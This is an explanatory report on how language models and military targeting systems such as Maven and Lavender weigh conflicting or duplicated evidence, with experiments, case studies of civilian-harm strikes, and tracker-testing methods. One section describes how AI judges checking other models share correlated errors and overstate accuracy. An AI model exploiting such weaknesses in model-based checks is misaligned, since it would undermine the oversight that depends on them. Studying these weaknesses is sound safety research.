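Adding a wrong document to a correct one lowered the models' confidence less than it lowered their accuracy. Accuracy dropped by 9 points and average confidence by 5 when the wrong document came second. When it came first, accuracy dropped by 20 points and confidence by only 6. Reversing the order of the documents changed between 11% and 25% of the answers, depending on the model.

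Four of the six models became more certain when a correct document was placed before a wrong one, even though the evidence had gone from one-sided to contradictory. This isn't always a mistake, because the correct document may agree with what the model already knew. But it means that a rise or fall in confidence can't be used to detect conflict between sources.

All six models did better when the correct document came first. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were also in Kawada and Kellis's arithmetic tests, where later messages had more influence. Whether earlier or later text has more influence therefore seems to depend on the task and the prompt layout as well as the model.

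The confidence that models state in words may respond even less to conflict. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a correct passage, then added two passages supporting a wrong answer. In the two models they examined closely, stated confidence stayed about the same, while calibration error rose by about a third. Adding passages that were merely unhelpful raised confidence.

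They improved calibration by training models on about 2,000 examples. One of their training rules, that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when passages contradict each other, is questionable. This can work for trivia, but a model knows nothing about an unfamiliar building beyond what the passages say, so it would discard its only evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, instead trained models to match their confidence to how often they answered correctly with each set of evidence. This cut the Brier score by up to 60% on medical diagnosis and on questions that require combining several facts.

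A written report can hide a disagreement between sources even when it states no number. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B answer 100 contentious questions from documents that disagreed. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the answers were supported by one document and contradicted by another. The scoring credited hedging by counting a claim that acknowledged both sides as supported by both. Instructions to be balanced lowered the share of conflicting claims by at most two percentage points, and the most insistent version raised it for Qwen3-32B.

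### Why do forecasting results look better?

AI systems now do well in contests that reward accurate probabilities. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year before that it was 20 points.

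These results are compatible with the experiments on conflicting documents. A forecasting score covers a whole set of questions, so a system can match professionals overall while handling the few questions with contradictory evidence badly. Matching professionals also doesn't imply perfect calibration. The forecasting entrants are complete systems that may search for evidence, pool several forecasts and correct the result using past questions, whereas most of the conflict experiments tested single small models on documents chosen for them.

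The form of the question probably matters too. A forecaster estimates the probability of an event, often starting from how frequently such events happen, whereas in the other tests a model chooses an answer and then rates its confidence in that answer. The errors can also run in opposite directions, since Alur and colleagues' forecasting system was too cautious before they adjusted it.

Arithmetic is no longer the main obstacle for the best models. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested models on invented proteins, with a fixed starting probability for each type and known rules linking the types to experimental results. Models broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also came close to the correct probabilities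 on problems with no exact formula.

A real report on the building would rarely state how often its source is wrong, or whether the source makes the same mistakes as the model reading it. The model has to estimate both, and any error in those estimates will affect the final probability even if the arithmetic is flawless. Forecasters can improve their estimates as they learn the outcomes, but an analyst may never find out what the building was.

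## Do language models count the same evidence twice?

Double counting is easiest to measure when the prompt states exactly how dependent the reports are, because any error then comes from how the model weighs the evidence and not from a wrong guess about the sources. Shao and colleagues ran such a test in October 2026. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact with a stated prior probability of 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources each send three reports about the fact, and each report has a 65% chance of being right.

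The program that generates the cases sets the dependence through a hidden step. Each source first gets its own reading of the fact, which is right with probability a. Each of its three reports then states that reading, except that with probability e it states the opposite. A report is right if both steps go well or both go wrong, so

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = 0.65

With a = 1 and e = 0.35, all errors arise separately in each report, so the reports are independent. With a = 0.65 and e = 0, all errors come from the shared reading, so a source's three reports are identical. Two settings in between give correlations of 0.3 and 0.6.

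The prompt gives all these numbers and shows which source sent each report, so Bayes' rule yields a single right answer. When all three of a source's reports are "yes", their likelihood ratio is

(a(1 − e)³ + (1 − a)e³) / ((1 − a)(1 − e)³ + ae³)

At a correlation of 0.3, where a is 0.749 and e is 0.199, three agreeing reports from one source have a likelihood ratio of 2.87, compared with 1.86 for a single report and 6.4 for three independent ones. If a source's three reports split two to one, they count as exactly one report for the majority side. In one sample prompt, the prior is 50%, the correlation is 0.3, one source reports "yes" three times, and the other reports "yes", "no" and "yes". The odds in favor of "yes" are 2.87 × 1.86 = 5.3 to 1, or a probability of 84%. Treating all six reports as independent would give 92%.

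Four commercial models answered 2,976 cases each. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the right probability on all but three of their 5,952 answers. The table shows how many independent reports each model treated three agreeing reports from one source as being worth:

| Correlation | Right weight | Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
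| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

Haiku double counted, giving three copies of "yes" a weight of 2.9, which turns an even chance into 86% instead of 65%. Luna instead stayed too close to the prior, repeating it in more than half of its answers. Two older open models gave copies even more weight than Haiku did, 3.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.5 for Gemma-3-27B.

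The models' settings explain some of these differences. Opus and Sol reasoned before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning turned off. Haiku could still write out some working. When a later prompt forbade this, its exact matches fell from 375 to 75 of 998 cases.

Because the correlation is rarely known in practice, Shao and colleagues reran 998 cases without a, e or the numerical correlation, and described the dependence only as "low", "moderate", "high" or "very high". The prompt still stated how reliable the reports were and which ones shared a source. Exact matches fell from 998 to 319 for Opus and 435 for Sol, but the models no longer had the numbers they needed to calculate the answer. They were not told, for example, that "low" meant no correlation at all. Their weights stayed fairly close to the correct ones. At a correlation of 0.3, Opus gave three agreeing reports a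 weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70, which raises an even chance to 76% instead of 74%. The rerun was exploratory and came after the main test, so the wording may not account for the whole change.

### Why "count each source once" can do harm

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested the instruction "for each source, use only its earliest original report and count it once". This handles copies correctly but discards evidence in other cases. In the sample prompt, both sources' first reports are "yes", so following the instruction gives 78% instead of 84%. If the "no" had been its source's first report, the same six reports would give 50%.

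To measure the effect, the researchers compared each model's answers with and without the instruction on the same cases:

gain = average of [(answer without it − right answer)² − (answer with it − right answer)²]

A positive gain means that the instruction moved the answers closer to the right ones. It equals the expected improvement in the Brier score.

| Correlation | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
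|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0440 | −0.0441 | −0.0295 | +0.0140 |
| 0.3 | −0.0228 | −0.0230 | −0.0066 | +0.0022 |
| 0.6 | −0.0123 | −0.0123 | +0.0095 | +0.0047 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.0302 | +0.0030 |

At zero correlation, the instruction worsened Opus's and Sol's Brier scores by 0.044, a large loss given that even perfect answers would score 0.133 there. Both models had been right without the instruction, and they followed it perfectly. The instruction improved Haiku's score when the reports were copies, because Haiku had been overcounting them.

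Luna's gain at zero correlation is stranger, because Luna hardly followed the instruction. Its answers matched the rule's in only 165 of 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior. The instruction apparently prompted Luna to use more of the evidence, so checking whether a model follows an instruction is a poor way to tell whether the instruction helps.

Much of the harm comes from keeping only the first report. At a correlation of 0.3, the rule's own squared error is 0.024, worse than the 0.009 from treating all six reports as independent. Taking the majority of each source's three reports would cut it to 0.005. The researchers also tried a vaguer note, saying that copies add nothing but that separate reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it improved Haiku's score on copies by only 0.003, a tenth of the improvement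 from the stricter instruction.

#### Deciding whether to use the instruction

Outside such a test, nobody knows the right probability for each case, but an organisation can use past cases with known outcomes instead. It can run its system on each case with and without the instruction and subtract one Brier score from the other. The part of the score that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid cancels out on average. Shao and colleagues recommend adopting the instruction only if the whole confidence interval for the gain lies above a margin that covers the extra running cost. The result applies only to the model and prompt tested, so changing either means repeating the comparison.

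The result also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose a system treats the building's three reports, each 80% reliable, as independent. If they are copies, counting the source once improves the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.160. If they are independent, counting only one worsens the score from 0.085 to 0.160. The instruction therefore improves the average score only if more than about 69% of buildings have copied reports, and testing it on an unrealistic share of copies would lead to the wrong conclusion. Where false confidence is especially harmful, the organisation should compare expected losses instead of Brier scores, and the instruction could be worthwhile with a smaller share of copies.

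### Recognising a shared origin without using it

One clinical trial often produces several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models treat such papers as separate evidence. In one example, the claim is that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model first gets the main report of a trial called STRIVE. The two candidates for additional evidence are a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial, ARISE.

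The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on three medical claims, each with its own set of papers. When they asked which candidate paper came from an independent study, GPT-5.5 identified the separate trial in all 10 calls per claim. They also added one of the papers to the evidence and asked for an overall assessment, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration. When the added paper was a second one from the same trial, GPT-5.5 counted it as independent in all 5 calls per claim. In all 45 control calls, which added either an exact repeat or nothing, it treated the evidence as duplicated or unchanged.

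This resembles the experiments on track records, where models could name the more reliable source and still not follow it. The two requests were separate, though, so GPT-5.5 didn't have its earlier answer when it assessed the evidence.

Grouping the papers by trial stopped GPT-5.5 from counting the same evidence twice in two later families. The researchers labelled each paper with its trial and told the model to combine the evidence by trial. False credit fell from 4 of 5 calls to none in each family, and GPT-5.5 still credited the separate trial every time. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, gave false credit in every call even with the grouping.

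Five families are a small sample. Repeated calls show only that an answer is stable and don't add cases. The families weren't chosen at random, and even if they had been, finding the mistake in all five would be compatible with a true rate as low as 55%. The main measure was a yes-or-no field, so the study doesn't show how much the mistake inflates a model's confidence.

Grouping reports by source may do little on its own. When Shao and colleagues listed reports under source headings without any instruction, the average error of the four commercial models hardly changed. For copied reports, the headings cut Qwen2.5-32B's squared error by about a third but nearly doubled Gemma-3-27B's. The groups also need to be correct. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) found that, with the content fixed, wrongly splitting one group increased the evidence's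 influence on models' decisions by 10 to 33 percentage points, while wrongly merging groups reduced it by 9 to 32.

### Can repetition outweigh a better source?

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, place or product, and measured how adding a source's name to each table shifted the models' answers. Eleven of the 13 favoured both government bodies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

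The researchers then set one government table against a conflicting table from a social media user. Showing the user's table twice shifted the answers toward it by an average of 30 percentage points, enough for all 13 models to prefer it. Showing identical tables from two different users shifted the answers by 34 points. But when a single table named both users, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government table. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

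A prompt that warned models to ignore simple repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Training Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer to a repeated table as the original model gave to a single one worked better. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition from 33 to 7 points when a government source conflicted with a social media user. The trained model also distinguished less between two users with separate tables and two users named above one table. That is useful if the separate tables are copies, but it could make the model discount independent confirmation.

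The models in these tests had to choose an answer without reasoning first, which may have made them more susceptible. But forced choice doesn't fully explain the effect. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), models could answer "unsure" when judging false news reports about invented people. The model phi4 called a claim true 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three identical copies. Gemini Pro's rate rose from 11% to 59% with three copies, and to 100% with three differently worded reports. A note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story helped some models but made no significant difference to phi4 or Llama 3.2.

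### Using one model to check another

Organisations often use one language model to check another's answers, but the check is less useful if both tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for company, architecture and size.

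Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for checking the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the checker, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the checker had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because the checker rejected right answers to questions it had gotten wrong.

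Suppose a model checks another model's answers to 100 four-choice questions and approves those that match its own. The checker is right on 80 questions and the other model on 60, and both are right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they picked their wrong answers at random, they would match on about 5 of the 15. The checker would then approve 60 answers, and 92% of those would be right. Kim and colleagues found that models on the first leaderboard agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. At that rate, the two models would match on 9 of the 15, and the checker would approve 64 answers, of which 86% would be right.

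Adding more AI judges helps less when their errors are correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, choose the better of two responses. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so by the effective-number formula they were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91% to 93% of the pairs in one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

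Mixing strong and weak models made the panel more diverse but not always more accurate. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But on that dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, which was harder for the leading models, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number measures how precisely a panel estimates an average, so it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right.

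A different type of model may not provide an independent check either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared how language models and specialised decision models, including Jev, grade against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they reasoned at length. The models may share biases from training. They may also have read the criteria more literally than the human graders did, in which case some of the "errors" are differences of interpretation. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure how a checker errs on each model it checks.

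## What is known about AI that combines evidence for military targeting?

Armed forces publish little about how well their targeting software performs. The best-documented system is the US military's Maven Smart System, decision-support software from the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over soon afterwards.

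### What does Maven do?

The Maven Smart System shows drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added many more. Before Maven, analysts had to consult separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's first director, said people spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

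Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A person can check the label and select the target. The software then ranks the available means of attack by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Palantir later added large language models, starting with Anthropic's Claude. Analysts can ask the models questions in ordinary language and use them to look for patterns across thousands of detections. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how the models also summarise documents. In 2026, after a dispute over limits on Claude's use, the US government ordered its agencies to replace it. Results from testing the system with Claude may not apply once another model replaces it.

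People formally make the targeting decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March 2026 that humans would always decide what to shoot and when. According to The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), legal advisers review proposed targets and a three-star commander usually approves them. Public sources don't show what these people see on screen or how long they spend on each target.

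CSIS reports that the US used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, ten times what was possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a team of about 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. These figures measure speed and labour, but not how many of the targets were correct.

### One map or one probability?

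Accounts of Maven use the word "fusion" for two things, display and calculation. In display, a radar image and a photograph of the same building appear at the same place on a map, and an analyst decides what they mean together. In calculation, software combines the two into one probability that the building is a military site. This requires a likelihood for each image and an assumption about how dependent the images are on each other.

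Public sources establish that Maven displays data together and that it suggests and prioritises targets, so it must have some way of ranking them. None of these sources describes a single probability calculated from all the data, or explains how the software would treat data that conflict or share an origin. If Maven only displays the data, the analyst has to avoid double counting, and may mistake three markers from one informant for three confirmations.

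The detection models are the components most likely to produce confidence scores. Object detectors generally give each box they draw around an object a score between 0 and 1, and the software shows only the boxes that score above a chosen threshold. Published accounts of Maven describe the boxes but not the scores, so it is unclear whether users see the scores or what threshold applies.

Even a well-calibrated score would help with only a narrow question. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a case from the 2019 raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat. He said that they were farm labourers driving home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

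If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly identified a vehicle, and the mistake was to infer that the vehicle was a threat. Suppose a detector gives a 95% probability that an object is a vehicle, and 10% of vehicles in the area are hostile. The probability that the object is a hostile vehicle is then 9.5%. Anyone deciding whether to attack who reads the detector's score as that probability overstates it by a factor of ten.

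### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said at least 175 people were killed, many of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found that the US was responsible and that Centcom officers had created the coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

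In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted Cooper saying the full investigation was "coming to an end". But in July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had neither released the findings nor directly accepted blame. Public knowledge of the causes therefore comes mostly from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

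#### How the record went out of date

The school building was once part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The Post's analysis of satellite images shows that a wall separated it from the base in 2015 and that it had its own entrances by early 2016. Google Earth images show an outdoor play area as early as 2017.

An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report on the investigation. The targeting records centre on a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes a separate surveillance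 tool that also picked up the changes, but whose findings never reached the database.

People reviewed the school several times without updating its entry. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Tim Kaine's office complained that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target. If each review started from the same record, the later ones added no more evidence than the copied reports in the building example, even though a series of reviews can look like repeated confirmation.

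The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. But images from 2019 should already have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area, so their age can't be the whole explanation. Albergotti's sources say officials failed to recognise subtle changes, and that a reviewer who didn't compare newer images with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the entry.

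Old records can produce overconfidence even if they were accurate at first. Suppose a record that labels a building as military has a 98.5% chance of being right when analysts enter it, and 1% of such buildings turn civilian each year. The chance that the record is still right falls below the 95% threshold during the fourth year and reaches 89% after ten years. Out of 1,000 such records, about 109 would then be wrong, compared with 15 expected at the start. Software that still displays the original confidence would hide this increase.

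CNN reported that important databases flagged the information on possible Iranian targets as badly outdated, but that senior commanders overrode these warnings and approved strikes, including the one on the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

#### Did AI contribute?

Albergotti reported in March 2026 that people were to blame. According to his sources, the military would have selected the base in advance, probably from a list the US had compiled over decades. AI mainly helped find unknown or moving targets. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site hadn't already been on a list, and warned against assuming that Maven or generative AI was involved.

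Other reports describe a larger role for the software in the campaign. The Post says Maven identified targets for the operation, issued precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets. The New York Times's sources, however, said officers created the coordinates for the school. Both accounts could be true if the officers created those coordinates in Maven, but no public source confirms that they did.

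Even the distinction between an old list compiled by people and an AI system is unclear. A former senior official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that agencies build their target databases on Maven, and that people might not look at an entry again until someone considers a strike. Baker (2026), in *Kill Chain*, argues that the public debate wrongly centred on whether Claude had selected the school, when the operation's targeting ran on Maven.

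There is no public evidence that an AI model mistook the school for a military building. It is more plausible that AI contributed indirectly. Three people familiar with vetting told the Post that older targets may not have received updated checks because of the operation's speed and scale, which Maven helped make possible. Commanders could still have slowed down. US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, that checks the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

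#### What kind of failure was it?

The root failure was in the data, because the target record described a use of the building that had ended about a decade earlier. The system then failed to show the people deciding that the evidence conflicted. The 2019 note contradicted the target record, but the two sat in unconnected systems. No fusion rule can measure a conflict between two reports if it receives only one of them.

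The strike can't strictly be called a calibration failure, because nobody has published a probability for this target and one case couldn't show that the probability was wrong. Better calibration alone might not have prevented the strike, because commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings about the age of the intelligence. A general warning that much of the intelligence on Iran is old does little to show which entries are wrong. A message that an analyst thought this particular building had changed would have been much harder to ignore.

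According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, Centcom has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. The Decoder mentions a proposal to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps. This check would be valuable because its errors are probably fairly independent of those in a military database. It would work best as a reason to stop a strike rather than to approve one, because public maps can be incomplete. If they show only 60% of the schools in a region, the check would miss the other 40%.

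### What happened in Kabul in 2021?

On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US forces were expecting another attack after a bombing at the airport, and they had intelligence about a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one for about eight hours. People combined the evidence wrongly even though they had a long stretch of live video. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers that observers suspected of holding explosives probably held water.

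Lieutenant General Sami Said, the US Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. He found no violation of the law of war, but he did find errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. He recommended having a separate team challenge assessments before a strike.

The effect can be large even if each misreading is small. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car carries a bomb, and its driver then does five things that are equally likely with or without a bomb. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 10%. An observer who thinks each one doubles the odds of a bomb multiplies the odds by 32 and reaches a probability of 78%. The five readings are dependent, because the same initial belief distorts all of them. Analysts made a similar mistake when they judged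 Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002.

Connecting more databases could have helped in Minab, where contrary evidence existed but didn't reach the people making the decision. In Kabul, observers saw the driver's ordinary errands and interpreted them as suspicious, so more video might only have given them more ambiguous signs to misread.

### What is known about Israel's Lavender system?

Yuval Abraham's April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call describes Lavender, a system that reportedly used surveillance data to give people in Gaza a single score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham about the system. At one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

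According to the officers, the army approved wide use of its lists after staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been wrongly marked. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Such a short check can't correct many of the errors.

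The Israeli army disputes this account. It said it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about whether Lavender combines data for people to judge or calculates the judgment itself, and outsiders can't settle it without access to the system.

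The reported 90% is an accuracy rate for a group, so it wouldn't show that the scores were calibrated. For example, half of the people on the list might have had a 98% chance of being militants and the other half an 82% chance. One officer said the number of people marked kept changing, depending on where the army set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. Lowering the threshold adds people with weaker evidence, so an accuracy rate measured at one threshold doesn't apply at another. The 90% figure also depends on how the staff determined who was a militant. If they relied on the same intelligence as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes.

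Dependence between pieces of evidence could also inflate such scores. An Israeli intelligence commander's earlier book on target-finding software lists frequent changes of phone and address as possible signs of militancy. Families who flee their homes in wartime may also change both frequently, so a system that treated the two signs as independent evidence would count one displacement twice.

### Did Maven change civilian harm in Somalia?

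The military argues that better information makes strikes more precise. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, ask how armed forces could use AI to protect civilians. One way might be to have AI check more information before a strike. Albergotti argues that a closer look at satellite images or a simple internet search could have prevented the Minab strike, and that AI can take in far more information than human teams.

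Evidence from actual operations is much thinner. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, used records from Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, to compare the two years before and after Maven's AI reached Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

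| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from there being more strikes. At the earlier death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to a little over 30 in 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

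Other changes happened at about the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The designation loosened a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would be unharmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. Because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, outsiders can't compare them with strikes that didn't.

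The analysis therefore can't show that Maven caused more deaths. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is well supported for Somalia. Maven may still have contributed to more deaths by finding more targets, which was one of its aims, even if it made no individual strike less accurate.

The military has occasionally linked Maven to particular strikes. In February 2024, Centcom's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify targets in Iraq. Airwars reports that the US later admitted those strikes had caused one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. One admitted casualty isn't enough to calculate an error rate, because the number of correct identifications isn't public.

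### Which figures have been published?

The Pentagon's accuracy figures for Maven are several years old. Air Force Times cites data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Bot Mutiny cites Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* as reporting that the first models were less than 30% accurate, and sometimes less than 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. CSIS says that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024 but gives no newer accuracy figure.

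These numbers don't show whether Maven was overconfident, because its confidence scores aren't public. But if engineers adjusted the scores to match its average accuracy of 60%, the same scores would be about twice as high as they should be in bad weather, when accuracy falls to 30%.

There appear to be no published calibration figures for Maven or Lavender, such as reliability diagrams, Brier scores or tables comparing stated confidence with what investigators later found. Neither military has published how often a target that passed human review turned out to be civilian. Without that rate, no one can test whether adding AI to the human process has made targeting more or less accurate.

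## How should an AI system that combines evidence be tested?

Outsiders can't check the confidence of systems such as Maven or Lavender, but the organisations that run them could. A simulation is the easiest place to start, because the tester decides the true answer and how dependent the reports are on one another. The tester can then calculate the right probability for every case and compare the system's answer with it, without first collecting hundreds of outcomes. Shao and colleagues tested language models this way.

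### Is a tracker's stated error honest?

Engineers test trackers with the normalised estimation error squared, or NEES. For a position along a line, it is

NEES = (estimated position − true position)² / stated variance

When the tracker estimates several quantities, the formula uses the inverse of the covariance matrix instead of dividing by a single variance. If the stated uncertainty is right, the average NEES equals the number of quantities estimated. A higher average means the tracker is overconfident.

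One run is not enough to judge a tracker (*Recursive Distributed Collaborative Aided Inertial Navigation*, 2024), so testers average results over many simulated runs. *Harmonic Mean Density Fusion in Distributed Tracking* (2024) used 200 runs to test fused tracks. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) describes how to calculate the acceptable range for the average from the chi-square distribution. For 200 runs tracking a single quantity, a correct tracker's average falls between 0.81 and 1.21 in 95% of tests.

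If software averages two copies of one reading of the building's position as though they were independent, it reports half the real variance. Its NEES then averages 2, and it clearly fails the test. Milder dependence is harder to detect. The two vehicle trackers that shared only a motion model had a real variance of 0.67 and a reported variance of 0.5, so the average NEES is 1.33. A test with 200 runs would detect that about 83% of the time.

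*5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports on a simulated drone tracker whose normalized estimation error squared (NEES) averaged 23.29 when it should have averaged 4. The tracker's errors were therefore about 2.4 times as large as its uncertainty estimates implied. No single measurement-noise setting fixed this, partly because the tracker ignored correlations between errors on different axes.

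NEES penalises optimism and pessimism unequally, as *Matrix-Valued Measures and Wishart Statistics for Target Tracking Applications* (2024) notes. Halving the stated variance raises the average from 1 to 2, but doubling it lowers the average only to 0.5. Opposite errors can also cancel, for example if a tracker understates its error along the road and overstates it across the road. Conservative methods such as covariance intersection need a different pass rule. Covariance intersection scores about 0.5 on two equally good independent readings, so a tester should apply only the upper limit to it.

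NEES also requires the true position, which *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic* (2020) says is often unavailable outside simulations. A related statistic, the normalised innovation squared, compares each new measurement with the tracker's prediction, so it can be calculated during real operations. But it misses a constant bias in the tracker's only sensor, because the bias shifts the predictions and measurements together.

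### Changing one input at a time

For a yes-or-no judgment, the most informative test is to change one thing in a file and see how far the probability moves. For example, a tester could start with a file that has one report of "military" that is 80% reliable, then add a second of the same quality. A reasonable tolerance is a tenth of the weight of one report, or 0.14 on the log-odds scale. The last two columns show the answers from two simple methods.

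| Second report | Right probability | Pass range | Adding the log-odds | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded copy of the first | 80% | 78–82% | 94% | 80% |
| "Military", same source, correlation of 0.3 | 89% | 87–90% | 94% | 80% |
| "Military", independent | 94% | 93–95% | 94% | 80% |
| "Ordinary", independent | 50% | 47–53% | 50% | 50% |

Both methods fail two of the four tests. A tester who only added copies of existing evidence would approve averaging, even though averaging does not raise confidence when independent evidence agrees. The row with partial dependence matters because a system that counts each source once would pass the other three tests.

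The copy test should also include many copies, and the total movement should stay within the tolerance however many the tester adds. If each copy adds 0.14, ten of them have the same effect as a full independent report, and Curveball's story arrived in almost a hundred reports.

Real documents rarely state how reliable their sources are, so there is no exact right answer. The tester can still check the direction of the change:

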